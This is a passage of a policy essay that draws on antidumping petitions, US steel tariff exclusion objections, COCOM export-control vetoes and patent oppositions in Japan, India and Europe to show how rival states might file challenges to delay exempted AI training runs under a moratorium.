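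Staiger and Wolak could not observe motives, so they estimated the probability that each industry was a process filer. They expected this to be more likely in industries that were large, faced many imports, or had strong unions, which help companies organize and share the cost of a case. The estimates fitted the theory. Once spare capacity was accounted for, other signs of injury did not help predict when process filers would petition. As the table shows, imports fell immediately after process filers petitioned, and the later stages made little further difference. Over a 12-month case, the estimates imply that a process filer's petition reduced imports by about $34 million and an outcome filer's by about $16 million.

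The average probability of being a process filer was 3.5 percent, or about ten of the 338 industries. Steel mills had the highest probability, followed by makers of vehicle parts and cars. The rate at which petitions ended in duties was 5.5 times higher in the other industries than in the ten most likely to be process filers. In 1992, a trade lawyer told The Economist that $400,000 was "money well spent" on a case for a struggling steel mill, even without a final ruling.

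Process filers could bring much more than 3.5 percent of petitions, because a few industries file so often. US Steel alone took part in at least 245 of the 910 American cases from 1982 to 2000, according to Blonigen. But Blonigen also finds that 57 percent of the steel cases with an experienced petitioner ended in duties or a suspension agreement, compared with 59 percent in other industries. The period is longer than Staiger and Wolak's, but a success rate this high makes it doubtful that steel companies generally filed for the process alone.

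The filer's motive may also depend on the target. A follow-up study, *The Effect of Import Source on the Determinants and Impacts of Antidumping* (Staiger and Wolak, 1996), allowed for American companies using different strategies against different countries. Petitions against Canada and Mexico looked like process filing. Canadian and Mexican exporters depended heavily on the American market and held a large, stable share of it, so American companies had more to gain from restraining them. Investigations of these two countries reduced total US imports by 0.84 percent, and the remedies that followed reduced them by 0.25 percent. For Western Europe, the figures were 0.05 percent for investigations and 1.14 percent for remedies.

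### Petitions that companies withdraw

A petitioner can also use an investigation as leverage for a private deal. In *Why Are So Many Antidumping Petitions Withdrawn?* (1992), Prusa models a domestic and a foreign company that would both rather agree to limit competition than have duties imposed. The domestic company bargains using the threat of duties and withdraws its petition if it gets a good enough offer. Prusa found that settlements in cases from 1980 and 1981 affected the value of trade about as much as duties did, but Staiger and Wolak found no statistically significant effect of withdrawals on imports.

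Taylor, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission writing in a personal capacity, tested the idea on cases from 1990 to 1997. He left out those that ended in an official settlement, because such settlements would be expected to limit trade. For the remaining 21 cases, he compared monthly imports in the year before the petition with those in the year after its withdrawal. If the companies had made secret deals, imports should have fallen or become more expensive. Instead, their average value rose 21 percent. In the 16 cases with data on quantities and prices, quantities rose 30 percent and prices fell 10 percent on average.

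After Taylor allowed for exchange rates, industrial output and competing imports, only two of the 16 cases still looked like collusive settlements, those over Belgian steel wire rod and Canadian long-life milk. Thirteen of the 21 petitioners had withdrawn within two months, and Taylor thinks many realized they would lose. Most of these cases ended before importers had to post deposits, which may be why he found a clear fall in imports during the investigation in only one of them.

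Companies have nevertheless used the threat of a petition. Taylor describes American producers of ferrosilicon, an industrial metal, who formed a cartel in 1989, cut their own capacity and presented the resulting drop in sales as injury from imports. They won duties against five foreign competitors in 1993. When Brazilian producers entered the market, the cartel invited them to join. The Brazilians declined, then faced a petition and later duties.

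Taylor's results are less reassuring when the challenger is a government. He argues that, contrary to what Prusa assumed, US antitrust law forbids private settlements that fix prices or limit imports, and this may have deterred companies from making them. Antitrust law would not stop a state from dropping its challenge to a training run in return for a trade concession.

### Experienced filers

Companies may get better at using the procedure with practice. Blonigen compared American industries and petitioners that had filed before with those that had not, controlling for import competition, industry growth and other influences. The table shows the results.

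| | No earlier petition | Earlier petition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an industry files in a given year | 2% | 9% |
| Chance that a case ends in duties | 41% | 54% |
| Chance of a suspension agreement | 3% | 7% |

Experienced petitioners also got dumping margins about 12.5 percentage points lower than newcomers did. Blonigen argues that experience makes filing cheaper, so companies bring weaker cases they would once have skipped. They still win more often because they have learned how to argue injury, the issue that usually decides a case. The pattern is similar when the steel industry is excluded.

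These results do not fit process filing very well. If experienced companies were filing more petitions mainly to harass competitors, their success rate should have fallen, as Blonigen's model predicts for cases meant to support collusion, but it rose. However, a filer who has learned to win weak cases may be harder to deter than one who loses them, because penalties for losing would rarely apply.

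### Why more companies don't petition

Few industries ask for an investigation, which is puzzling if an investigation alone reduces competition. Staiger and Wolak give cost as one reason. A case could easily cost $500,000 or more in the 1980s, and without duties the protection lasted only about a year. Companies also had to organize a joint petition, even though those that stayed out would share the benefit. In a comment on the study, Michael Katz added that a credible threat of a petition may restrain foreign companies even if nobody files one, so the measured effects could understate the law's full effect.

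*Signaling Costs* (Malhotra 2008) suggests that companies may also worry about their reputation. Investors could take a petition as a sign that the company's costs are too high to compete. In a declining industry, they might see it more favorably, as a sign that the company expects to stay in business.

Companies also seem to wait until they are in trouble before they petition. Hillberry and McCalman (2011), in *What Triggers an Anti-Dumping Petition?*, studied monthly imports in the two years before 106 American investigations. The countries named in a petition had usually been taking import share from other foreign suppliers for some time. Then, shortly before the filing, demand fell for imports of the product from all countries. Similar products whose makers did not petition went through the first change but not the second.

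This makes it unlikely that companies file at random or whenever they can afford to. It doesn't settle their motives, because a fall in demand makes injury easier to prove but also creates spare factory capacity, which is when Staiger and Wolak expect process filers to act. It also doesn't mean that the foreign companies had just done something wrong, since demand fell for everyone's imports.

### Applying this to training runs

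The trade record suggests that a challenge could harm a respondent before any ruling, but also that most states might file to win. The timing of the harm would depend on when a stay is allowed. In most antidumping cases, imports fell only after officials made a preliminary finding. Requiring a similar finding before a stay would delay the harm, but might not prevent much of it if challengers obtained that finding as easily as petitioners did in the 1980s. An automatic stay would stop the run on the day of the filing, which is more than even a process filer gets in an antidumping case.

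A challenge could do damage even without a stay. If the deciding body could later order the developer to delete the model, the developer would be like an importer who may owe a duty on goods already bought. The developer might pause the training run voluntarily, or its investors and customers might hold back until the ruling.

Only an estimated 3 or 4 percent of industries were process filers, but the share would probably be higher among states. Duties can protect an industry for years and an investigation for only about one, so most petitioners have good reason to care about the ruling. In AI, a short delay could help a state nearly as much as winning the challenge. Legal costs would also deter governments less than companies, since a government does not have to persuade its competitors to share them. A government might still hesitate to file if filing would make its own developers appear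 to be falling behind.

Process filers would also be much harder to identify among states. Staiger and Wolak needed six years of cases from hundreds of industries to estimate which industries were probably process filers, and they could not establish the motive behind any one petition. Under a moratorium with few exemptions and only two or three states able to contest them, a comparable record could take decades to build.

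## When competitors may object to an exemption: steel tariffs and Cold War export controls

In March 2018, the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on many steel products and 10 percent on many aluminum products. It did so under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. An American company that needed a foreign product could ask the Commerce Department to exclude that product from the tariff, and American metal producers could object to the request.

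A steel producer that objects to a tariff exclusion wants to keep an existing restriction in force, while an antidumping petitioner asks for a new one. The exclusion process is therefore closer than antidumping to a dispute over an exempted training run. Companies filed 324,284 exclusion requests in a little over three years, which left a large public record. Western governments ran a similar system during the Cold War, in which any one of them could block another's exception to their shared export controls.

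### From request to decision

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the exclusion process several times. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) explains that the importer had to file a separate request for each product, stating its chemical composition, dimensions, quantity and country of origin. Customs officials checked that the description matched the product's tariff code. If it didn't, or if information was missing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security rejected the request and the importer had to start again.

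The bureau posted each accepted request online, and American producers had 30 days to object. An objector had to state that it could supply enough of the same product, or a suitable substitute, within eight weeks. In September 2018, the bureau began allowing the importer to file a rebuttal and the objector to respond with a surrebuttal. For the six months before that, importers had no formal way to reply to a competitor's claims.

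Another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration, then compared the filings and recommended a decision to the bureau. An exclusion normally lasted a year or until the importer had used up the approved quantity. After that, the importer had to apply again, and producers had another chance to object.

If nobody objected, the bureau assumed that no American producer could supply the product and skipped the technical evaluation. An objection therefore removed a presumption in the importer's favor and lengthened the wait.

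### What the denial rates show

Requests that drew an objection did much worse than those that didn't. The table gives GAO's figures for decisions up to November 2019.

| | Requests decided | Denied | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, with an objection | 13,862 | 11,329 | 82% |
| Steel, no objection | 53,648 | 7,404 | 14% |
| Aluminum, with an objection | 1,009 | 478 | 47% |
| Aluminum, no objection | 7,893 | 582 | 7% |

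Commerce denied 9,164 steel requests solely for technical errors, such as a wrong tariff code. Judging by the totals, such errors explain almost every denial of a request that drew no objection, and about 1,760 denials of requests that did. For the other contested requests it denied, Commerce found that an American producer could supply the product. It made this finding for 69 percent of contested steel requests and about 44 percent of contested aluminum requests.

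These rates do not show that producers abused the process. A company has the most reason to object when it makes the product and wants the sale, and Commerce was supposed to deny those requests. If every producer had been honest and well informed, the gap between contested and uncontested requests might have been even wider.

It is also hard to tell why a few companies filed so many of the objections. Five companies filed about 49 percent of the 28,400 steel objections, and five filed 87 percent of the 4,624 aluminum objections. They may have been campaigning deliberately against imports, or they may be among the few American companies that make these products. About 80 percent of the aluminum requests that drew objections were for plates, sheets and strip.

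A high success rate also does not show that the objections were sound. Commerce relied on what the two sides wrote and did not check whether an objector could produce the metal. Officials told GAO it would be inappropriate for them to tell a company how much it could supply to a particular customer. Both sides had to certify that their statements were true, and a willfully false statement was a crime. But by July 2021, the department's inspector general had received only eight complaints about the process.

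Commerce denied 222 exemption requests even though every objecting producer had said it would need more than eight weeks to make the product. Officials explained that they could allow a longer time if it still met the importer's needs, for example because the foreign supplier would take even longer.

Importers could also game the process by asking for more steel than they needed. If an importer asked for 100,000 pounds and the objector could make only 80,000, Commerce would probably find the American supply insufficient. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers had used only a small part of the quantities Commerce approved through September 2021. Langevin, who had worked for the contractor that evaluated contested requests, says in *Troubling Relief* (2021) that many importers asked for more than they normally used because they did not know how long the tariffs would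 last.

Companies could also use objections as leverage in negotiations. Langevin writes that importers and producers increasingly used the process to negotiate purchase agreements. Commerce officials said an importer might withdraw its request because it had reached a deal with an objector. However, importers withdrew only about 1 percent of the requests they had filed by mid-2019, and some did so to correct an error or file again on a new website. If objectors often won concessions, importers usually did not withdraw their requests in return.

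### How long an objection held up a decision

Commerce aimed to process a request within 60 days if no one objected. The target rose to 112 days if a producer objected, 134 if the importer filed a rebuttal, and 149 if the objector then filed a surrebuttal. These targets excluded the initial check for errors, which took about another month for steel.

In the first period, Commerce missed its targets for 75 percent of uncontested requests and 96 percent of contested ones. In a sample of contested requests, the phases after the initial check took an average total of 189 days for steel and 192 days for aluminum. By November 2019, Commerce had taken more than a year to decide 841 requests.

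Objectors were only partly to blame for the delays. Commerce had expected 4,500 requests and 1,500 objections, but it received more than 100,000 requests and 30,000 objections. Staff had to download the requests by hand from a website designed for public comments, and they once left 393 requests from 2018 undecided until at least October 2019. Commerce also required separate requests for products that differed only slightly in size. It rejected one importer's request four times in 16 months because of errors.

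Commerce decided requests much faster after it opened a dedicated website in June 2019 and hired more staff. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021) covers requests filed on the site up to June 2021. Uncontested requests took about 45 days on average, and contested ones took 143. Only 8 percent of uncontested requests missed the target, compared with 36 percent of contested ones. A quarter of the contested aluminum requests took more than 275 days.

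The later figures are a better guide to the effect of an objection in a working system. Contested requests took about 98 days longer than the others, well over the 60-day stay in the running example of State A and State B. Some of that difference may be due to contested products being more complicated. But the procedure itself added a reply from each side and a technical evaluation, so even a weak objection would have delayed the importer by several weeks.

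Waiting was less damaging for an importer than it would be for an AI developer. An importer could bring in the steel while its request was pending, pay the tariff, and claim a refund back to the filing date if Commerce approved the request. For example, an importer that brought in $1 million of steel on the day it filed would pay $250,000 in tariffs. If its cost of capital was 8 percent a year, a 143-day wait for the refund would cost it about $8,000, while a denial would cost it the full $250,000.

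On these invented figures, the ruling is worth about 30 times as much to the importer as a quick decision. The importer's American competitor would also care mainly about the ruling, because it might get the order if the exemption were denied. Most objectors were therefore probably outcome filers, although the wait could hurt an importer more if it was short of cash or had to quote customers a firm price.

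Steel importers could keep importing while their exclusion requests were pending and have the tariffs refunded if they succeeded, but a developer waiting for permission to train a model cannot recover the lost time. States would therefore probably object merely to cause delay more often than the steel exclusion process suggests. Letting the training run proceed during a challenge would reduce that incentive, but the training of a dangerous model could not be reversed as a tariff payment can.

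### Attempts to make objectors prove their claims

At the end of 2020, the Department of Commerce tried to reduce the number of requests. Its *Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Exclusions Process* (2020) created general exclusions, which any importer could use without applying. Commerce chose 123 tariff codes for these exclusions because producers had generally not objected to requests for those products. A year later, it withdrew 30 of the exclusions after finding errors in its analysis and checking more recent objections.

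The same rule made importers certify that they expected to use the full quantity they requested. It also let a producer object even if it could not deliver within eight weeks, provided it would be at least as fast as the foreign supplier. The producer did not have to be making the product already. Commerce changed the delivery requirement after American producers complained that it held them to a higher standard than their foreign competitors.

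General exclusions gave producers a new reason to object, because a record of objections could keep a whole category of products off the list instead of affecting a single request. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions of the Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Exclusions Process* (2023), a proposed rule, acknowledged that opponents could block a general exclusion by filing objections "regardless of the merits." It proposed to count only objections that producers had substantiated, and to grant general exclusions to products for which few objections succeeded. The bureau estimated that this could cut requests by up to a fifth.

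The proposal would also have required more from each objector. A producer would have had to show that it had sold the same product in the past 12 months, or had at least held sales talks with a company that wanted it. It would have had to certify that it made the product in the United States and would sell the importer the full quantity at market rates if asked within the next year. The bureau wanted fewer cases in which a producer objected successfully and then failed to supply the metal.

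A duty to supply is a clever way to test objectors because it places little burden on honest ones. A producer that wants the order will readily promise delivery, while one that only wants to obstruct a competitor has to risk a commitment it cannot meet. An equivalent for training runs is harder to design because a state that challenges a medical model on safety grounds isn't offering to supply a substitute, though it could commit to accepting the same safety conditions on its own runs.

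The bureau rejected a commenter's suggestion to bar objections from producers already operating at full capacity. It replied that such a producer might be adding capacity, which was one of the aims of the tariffs. It also declined to call customers to verify delivery times, and it refused to create an appeals process because an importer with new evidence could file again.

American producers pressed for changes in the other direction. Some argued that general exclusions exposed them to unfair competition and deprived them of the chance to object. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions of the Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Exclusions Process* (2024) removed 12 of the remaining 93 general exclusions and postponed the evidence rules for objectors. Four of the 12 covered product codes that one commenter had singled out on behalf of American makers of aluminum extrusions, long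 shaped pieces such as window frames. In September 2024, AEC (2024), the extruders' trade association, counted 193 denials and three approvals in two batches of aluminum decisions, and thanked its members for taking part.

The bureau never adopted the evidence rules. President Trump ended the exclusion process in February 2025, almost seven years after it began. States that draft a moratorium could learn from this to set the standard for challenges at the outset, because parties that benefit from a loose standard will have good reason to resist a later change.

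### The Mirror Metals ruling

Even without the proposed changes, the rules required objectors to support their claims. A court found in August 2026 that Commerce had not enforced this requirement. Mirror Metals, which sells stainless steel with special surface finishes, had filed 63 exclusion requests between October 2022 and March 2024. Three American producers objected, and Commerce denied all 63 requests based on objections from one of them, Outokumpu Stainless USA.

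Mirror Metals explained in one request that the closest American product had a different polish, reflectivity and clarity. Outokumpu objected without addressing these differences, calling the steel a "standard product" and saying that its Alabama mill could make it. Commerce acknowledged that the objection did not mention the particular finish, but accepted a general statement that Outokumpu could meet all the specifications.

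Mirror Metals also submitted evidence that this was untrue. It reported a 2022 phone call in which Outokumpu's managers said they could not make one of the finishes. In an email that November, Outokumpu said it could produce a similar finish only with outside processors. Commerce often replied that its expert "could not definitively connect" such evidence to the product in question, without explaining why.

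Kelly (2026), a judge on the US Court of International Trade, held in *Mirror Metals, Inc. v. United States* that the denials were arbitrary. Kelly pointed out that the regulations required Commerce to disregard an objection that did not answer the importer's specific claims. Commerce argued that it could rely on Outokumpu's statements because the company had made them under penalty of perjury. Kelly answered that "a certified ambiguous statement proves little." An objector takes little risk in certifying a vague statement, because it is hard to prove false.

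The judge did not find that Outokumpu had lied or that it had objected in order to harm a competitor. The ruling allowed Commerce to disregard emails more than 90 days old when Mirror Metals filed its request. It also gave Commerce 90 days to reconsider the denials or explain them better, so Mirror Metals could still lose. The case shows that weak objections could succeed, but 63 requests from one importer cannot show how often this happened.

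The case also shows the limits of a late ruling. When the ruling came, almost four years had passed since the first request, and the exclusion process no longer existed. If Commerce now decides in favor of Mirror Metals, Commerce can have the customs service recalculate the duties. If a rival blocked an AI developer's training run for four years, the developer would gain much less from winning, because its model would probably be obsolete.

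### When producers ask for wider tariffs

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Adoption and Procedures of the Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariff Inclusions* (2025) set out the process that replaced exclusions. It let American producers propose extending the tariffs to more products made from steel or aluminum. A producer or trade association had to show that imports of the product had increased in a way that threatened national security or undermined the aims of the tariffs. It could apply during a two-week window in May, September or January. The public then had 14 days to comment, and Commerce had to decide within 60 days of accepting the request.

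These requests worked more like antidumping petitions, except that no duty took effect until Commerce had ruled. An applicant gained little from delay, and the short deadline limited uncertainty for importers. But producers could still use the process to restrict their competitors. The law firm Thompson Coburn notes that the government added 407 tariff codes to the list in August 2025.

The inclusions process lasted only about a year. Thompson Hine's *President Trump Makes Major Changes to Section 232 Tariffs* (2026) explains that an April 2026 proclamation ended it after two rounds for steel and aluminum. The Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative now jointly decide which products to add, and they can do so at any time without asking for public comments. Producers can presumably still lobby for wider tariffs, but outsiders can no longer count their requests and compare them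 with the decisions.

### COCOM and the single veto

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to Communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which kept common lists of goods with military uses. A government that wanted to let a company sell a listed item, such as an advanced computer, could ask the committee for an exception. Exceptions required unanimous approval, so a single member could block the sale, much as either Council member can veto an exemption under the MIRI draft.

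COCOM is the closer match in one respect, because governments judged one another's exceptions. Many of those governments also had companies competing for the same orders. Allied exporters suspected that the United States sometimes held up their sales to help American companies. An exporter could lose a delayed sale if the customer would not wait, and the other members learned from the application what the exporter planned to sell.

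However, the United States also had security reasons to object, and it was generally stricter about trade with the Soviet Union than its allies were. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it adopted a policy of opposing exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, including sales by its own exporters, which suggests that it was not acting mainly for their benefit. Commercial motives may still have played a part in particular cases, especially when no American company wanted to make a similar sale.

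A fair test would compare how long American officials took to review allied sales with and without an American company competing for the order. Longer reviews when an American company was competing would support the allies' suspicion, provided that the goods were equally sensitive. COCOM's proceedings were confidential, so this comparison is difficult for outsiders to make. GAO could measure the effect of steel objections because Commerce published them along with the requests and decisions. States would be reluctant to publish the details of their training runs, but they could publish the date of each challenge, the state that filed it, and how long the decision took.

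## Challenges before and after approval: patent oppositions in Japan, India and Europe

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the filing date. An opposition is a request by a third party, usually a competitor, that a patent office refuse or cancel a patent, for example because someone had already published the invention.

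Some patent offices hear oppositions before they grant a patent, and others hear them afterwards, much as the US office reviews patents it has already issued. The timing determines what a competitor can gain from a weak case. An opposition before the grant works like a stay, because the applicant has to wait for its patent even if it wins. A competitor gains much less from an opposition after the grant unless it wins, because the owner usually keeps its patent during the dispute. Japan agreed in 1994 to move its oppositions from before the grant to after it.

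### Japan's pre-grant system

In the early 1990s, an examiner at the Japanese Patent Office who found no reason to reject an application published it for opposition. Competitors then had three months to object. Japanese applicants had 60 days to reply and foreign applicants six months, but the examiner had no deadline for a decision. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property Rights* (1993), competitors opposed 6.5 percent of applications in 1991, with an average of 1.8 opponents per opposed application.

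Examiners could handle the oppositions one at a time, so an applicant with six opponents might have to answer six sets of arguments, and a foreign company usually had to pay for a translation of each. A chemical company told GAO that six opponents had delayed its patent on a pigment for 11 years. The patent had one month of its term left when JPO issued it.

An opposition shortened the time a patent was in force because it delayed the grant but not the expiry date. A Japanese patent expired 15 years after the application was published for opposition or 20 years after filing, whichever came first. If the JPO published an application five years after filing and oppositions delayed the grant by four years, the owner had a patent for at most 11 years instead of nearly 15.

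American and Japanese patent attorneys said oppositions could delay a patent by two to five years. A European company said the average delay in biotechnology was three to four years, on top of the six years the Japan Patent Office (JPO) usually took without an opposition.

GAO also surveyed leading holders of US patents in chemicals, semiconductors and biotechnology. Of those that had applied for Japanese patents, 45 percent said someone had opposed at least one of their applications in the previous five years. About a quarter of this group reported more than five opponents.

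Some American companies believed their Japanese competitors were working together. In one case, 17 Japanese companies and one other competitor opposed an application for an advanced material. The American company's attorney said that none of the 17 cited any earlier patents that had not already been raised, and that their attachments all bore the same photocopier marks. The marks suggest that the opponents shared documents, but companies with the same honest objection might also share documents to save money. In another case, a biotechnology company faced 35 opponents over a breakthrough drug.

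American attorneys said that Japanese companies often opposed a patent application to pressure the applicant into a cross-license, an agreement in which two companies let each other use their patents. Japanese applicants usually settled by agreeing to one. American companies that were willing to license their technology told GAO they had few problems with oppositions, while those that wanted exclusive rights had more.

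One American chemical company said a Japanese competitor had aggressively opposed its patent application for a new plastic, then started selling a product that used the technology. Because the patent was still pending, the company felt it had to grant a license or earn nothing. But only 8 percent of the companies in the survey said they had definitely or probably transferred technology to Japanese companies solely to avoid patent problems.

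Most of this evidence about motives comes from companies that had faced oppositions and from their attorneys, who had reason to blame the other side. Even so, only 10 percent of the companies with opposed applications said the oppositions had harmed them to a great extent. Officials at European companies complained about similar delays but were satisfied overall with their patent protection in Japan.

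Oppositions were only one cause of delay in Japan. The Japan Patent Office had 955 examiners for the 369,396 applications it received in 1991, while the US office had 1,890 examiners for 178,083. A typical Japanese patent took six to seven years, compared with about 19 months in the United States.

The American company Allied-Signal faced delays from both the Japan Patent Office (JPO) and opponents. It had applied for Japanese patents on amorphous metals, which reduce energy losses in electrical transformers. The Japanese government was subsidizing a group of Japanese companies to develop the same technology. Allied-Signal asked JPO to examine one of its applications in 1979, but JPO did not publish it for opposition until 1986. Seven opponents then filed, and JPO took almost three and a half years to decide in Allied-Signal's favor. The patent was due to expire in 1997.

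Allied-Signal accused the JPO of deliberately delaying its patents so that Japanese competitors could catch up. One of those competitors had developed a similar technology by 1987. Based on these dates, the wait before the opposition stage was about twice as long as the opposition itself, so a rule against weak oppositions would have removed less than half of the delay. Allied-Signal filed a trade complaint with the US government in 1990. Japan settled the case by agreeing to protect the company's manufacturing rights until 1997 and to buy a set amount of the metal.

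### The 1994 agreement and its two remedies

In August 1994, Japan and the United States exchanged letters about their patent systems. American trade officials had said that Japan's system undercut American inventors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Japan Sign Accord on Patent Law*. The Embassy of Japan's *Japan Actions To Be Taken By The Patent Offices (1994)* committed the Japanese Patent Office to propose a law by April 1, 1995, so that a new opposition system could start by January 1, 1996. In return, the US office would propose publishing American applications after 18 months and giving outsiders a larger role in re-examining patents.

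Under the new Japanese system, competitors could file oppositions only after a patent was granted, according to the Japanese text of the agreement, JPO's *日米両国特許庁「共通の理解」〔第二パッケージ〕*. JPO would also combine all oppositions to a patent into one proceeding to save time.

Combining the cases would reduce the reward for repeated filings even if oppositions still came before the grant. Suppose State B from the running example and two allies each file a hopeless challenge to State A's training run. Each challenge costs $5 million and stops the run for the 60 days it takes to decide. State B pays for all three, and each day of delay is worth $5 million to it.

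| | Total delay | Value of the delay | Cost of filing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One challenge | 60 days | $300 million | $5 million | $295 million |
| Three challenges, heard in turn | 180 days | $900 million | $15 million | $885 million |
| Three challenges, heard together | 60 days | $300 million | $15 million | $285 million |

When the deciding body hears the challenges together, the second and third cost State B money without adding any delay. The first is still profitable because it stops the run for 60 days. If the run could continue during the challenge, State B would lose $5 million on each hopeless filing.

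Japan now hears oppositions after a patent is granted. According to the Japan Patent Attorneys Association (2025), anyone may file within six months of the patent's publication, but the opponent has only a limited role after that. The Japan Patent Office reviews the opposition, and the owner may respond or narrow the patent. A party with a direct interest can instead ask for an invalidation trial, in which both sides participate fully.

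Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office publishes its yearly status report for 2026* puts the average length of an opposition at 8.3 months, far shorter than the delays the attorneys described in 1993. The limited role of opponents may partly explain the improvement.

Competitors also seem to file fewer oppositions than before. The JPO issued 36,100 patents in 1991. Even if the 6.5 percent figure for that year covers only those patents, it implies more than 2,300 opposed applications, while the JPO completed 1,229 oppositions in the latest year. One would expect a fall if competitors had filed partly to cause delay. But some may now prefer an invalidation trial, where they can argue their case more fully.

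### India keeps the door open before grant

In India, according to Legal60, any person can oppose a patent application after the patent office publishes it and before the office grants the patent. Someone can therefore file a new opposition after an earlier one fails, as long as the office has not yet granted the patent. A company can also ask an individual to file on its behalf, because the opponent does not need a stake in the outcome.

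These open rules have a public purpose, especially for medicines. An invalid drug patent can keep cheaper versions off the market, so patients have as much reason to object as manufacturers do. Legal Era's *The Significance And Evolution Of Pre-Grant Opposition In India's Patent Landscape* describes recent changes to the system as an attempt to limit delays and frivolous filings while protecting patent quality and access to affordable treatment.

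India's government changed its rules on pre-grant opposition in March 2024. The final rules introduced a filing fee and an early check on the merits. *A Peek Behind the Curtains of the Patent Amendment Rules 2024* draws on documents from a right-to-information request and reports that the patent office and the ministry responsible for it took different approaches to pre-grant opposition.

Filing used to be free. Individuals, start-ups, small companies and educational institutions now pay 4,000 rupees and everyone else pays 20,000, which Conventus Law converts to about $50 and $250. The fee may discourage someone who files many oppositions at random, but it hardly matters to a drug company that wants to delay a competitor's patent. A single hopeless challenge would remain profitable for State B unless the fee exceeded $295 million.

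India charges twice as much for an opposition after a patent is granted as for one before. The Gazette of India's *Patents Amendment Rules 2024* (2024) sets the post-grant fee at 8,000 or 40,000 rupees. A government that mainly wanted to prevent delay would charge more for oppositions before the grant, since those can do more harm to an applicant with a valid invention.

The early check may help more than the fee. An official decides whether the opponent has a prima facie case, meaning one that looks sound before the other side has answered. If not, the official rejects the opposition after offering the opponent a hearing, according to Mondaq's *Patents Amendment Rules 2024 and Patent Second Amendment Rules 2024*. The applicant hears about the opposition only if it passes this check, and so doesn't have to spend money answering a hopeless one.

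The check still takes time. Managing IP's *India embarks on new patent regime with aim of streamlining procedures* notes that the official must rule within one month of the hearing, but this deadline does not limit how long the opponent waits for one. The new rules also cut the applicant's time to reply from three months to two. That can shorten a dispute, but it puts pressure on the applicant rather than the opponent who started it.

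### Europe's nine-month window

The European Patent Office (EPO) grants patents that can take effect in dozens of countries. Competitors have nine months after the grant to file an opposition, and three experienced examiners decide the case. Each side normally pays its own costs.

Managing IP's *Early Certainty from Opposition at the EPO* explains that an opposition does not suspend the patent, but an appeal suspends the decision on the opposition. An owner that loses can therefore appeal and keep its patent in force while the appeal is pending, so a slow procedure in Europe often helps the owner rather than the challenger.

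The table combines figures from EPO's *Statistics 2024* (2025) and the previous year's edition, EPO (2024).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents opposed | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| EPO rejected the opposition | 29% | 29% |
| EPO narrowed or otherwise amended the patent | 46% | 44% |
| EPO revoked the patent | 25% | 27% |
| Average time from the end of the nine months to a decision | 19.3 months | 20.5 months |
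| Decisions that a party appealed | 55% | 53% |

Competitors opposed a larger share of patents in the past. The share averaged about 4 percent from 2008 to 2016, according to epi Information's *Improved opposition statistics in the EPO annual reports*.

The European Patent Office (EPO) has been trying to speed up its decisions. In 2025, it finished 51.6 percent of standard oppositions, which have only one opponent, within 18 months, up from 38.1 percent the year before, according to its quality report. Disputes with several opponents may take longer. The EPO can also speed up an opposition that overlaps with a lawsuit over the same patent.

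An appeal adds to the wait, though the backlog is shrinking. The EPO's *Annual Report 2025 of the Boards of Appeal* (2026) records 2,220 pending technical appeals at the end of 2025, about a third fewer than a year earlier. Of these, 234 were more than two years old.

### Who opposes, and how often they are right

Competitors concentrate their oppositions in industries where a single patent can be very valuable. In 2024, they opposed 8.8 percent of European patents in food chemistry and 5.2 percent in pharmaceuticals, but only 0.3 percent in computer technology and 0.2 percent in semiconductors. Opposed drug patents faced an average of 2.5 oppositions each. This pattern fits GAO's observation that patents matter most for chemicals, drugs and biotechnology.

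The German manufacturer Henkel filed 53 oppositions in 2024, more than any other opponent, according to Mewburn Ellis' *Most active visible opponents at the EPO in 2024*. Yezhima IP's *Most active patent opponents at the EPO in 2024* adds that Henkel mainly targeted Unilever, a competitor in household products, and that the next most frequent opponents were two makers of generic drugs. Henkel still filed less than 2 percent of all oppositions, whereas five companies filed about half of the objections to American steel tariff exclusions.

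European companies do not seem to single out foreign patents. Competitors opposed 3.2 percent of patents with European owners, compared with 1.8 percent for American owners, 0.9 percent for Japanese owners and 0.4 percent for Chinese owners. Differences in the fields each country's companies patent in may explain some of the gap, since oppositions are rare in computing and electronics.

Some opponents probably want a settlement. According to epi Information, opponents sometimes withdraw after the owner grants them a license. The EPO attributes the steady rate of appeals to some patents being "highly contested for commercial and strategic reasons." But a company with a strong objection would also rather have a license than spend two years arguing, so a settlement does not show that the objection was weak.

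The results are better evidence that many oppositions have merit. In 2024, the EPO revoked or amended the patent in 71 percent of cases. Its appeal boards are, if anything, stricter with owners. In 2025, they set aside 9.9 percent of opposition decisions and revoked the patent for lack of inventive step, meaning the invention was too obvious. They set aside only 1.5 percent to save a patent that the EPO's examiners had revoked.

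Therefore, neither a large number of oppositions nor the fact that most come from competitors is proof of abuse. Competitors know the technology and have a reason to pay for the search that exposes a bad patent. Similarly, the state best able to recognize a disguised and dangerous AI training run may be a rival of the state conducting it.

The success rate is limited evidence, since some amendments may be too small to matter to the opponent or the public. Opponents also choose their targets, and they have little reason to attack a strong patent when doing so won't delay the grant. This might explain the high success rate in Europe, but timing cannot be the whole explanation. Japan also hears oppositions after the grant, and in 2024 the JPO narrowed some patents but revoked them in only 10.5 percent of cases.

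### Opponents who act for someone else

A company can oppose a patent without revealing its name by having someone else file the opposition. It might do this to avoid retaliation or to hide its plans for a new product. European lawyers call the substitute a straw man, who may be the company's attorney or a business set up for the purpose, such as one called Strawman Ltd.

Two disputes led to the main European ruling on straw men, the EPO Enlarged Board of Appeal's *G 3/97* (1999). In one, a patent searcher filed an opposition that repeated phrases from objections a third party had sent to the EPO. In the other, a seller of umbrellas and leather goods opposed a genetic engineering patent and refused to say whether he was acting for someone else.

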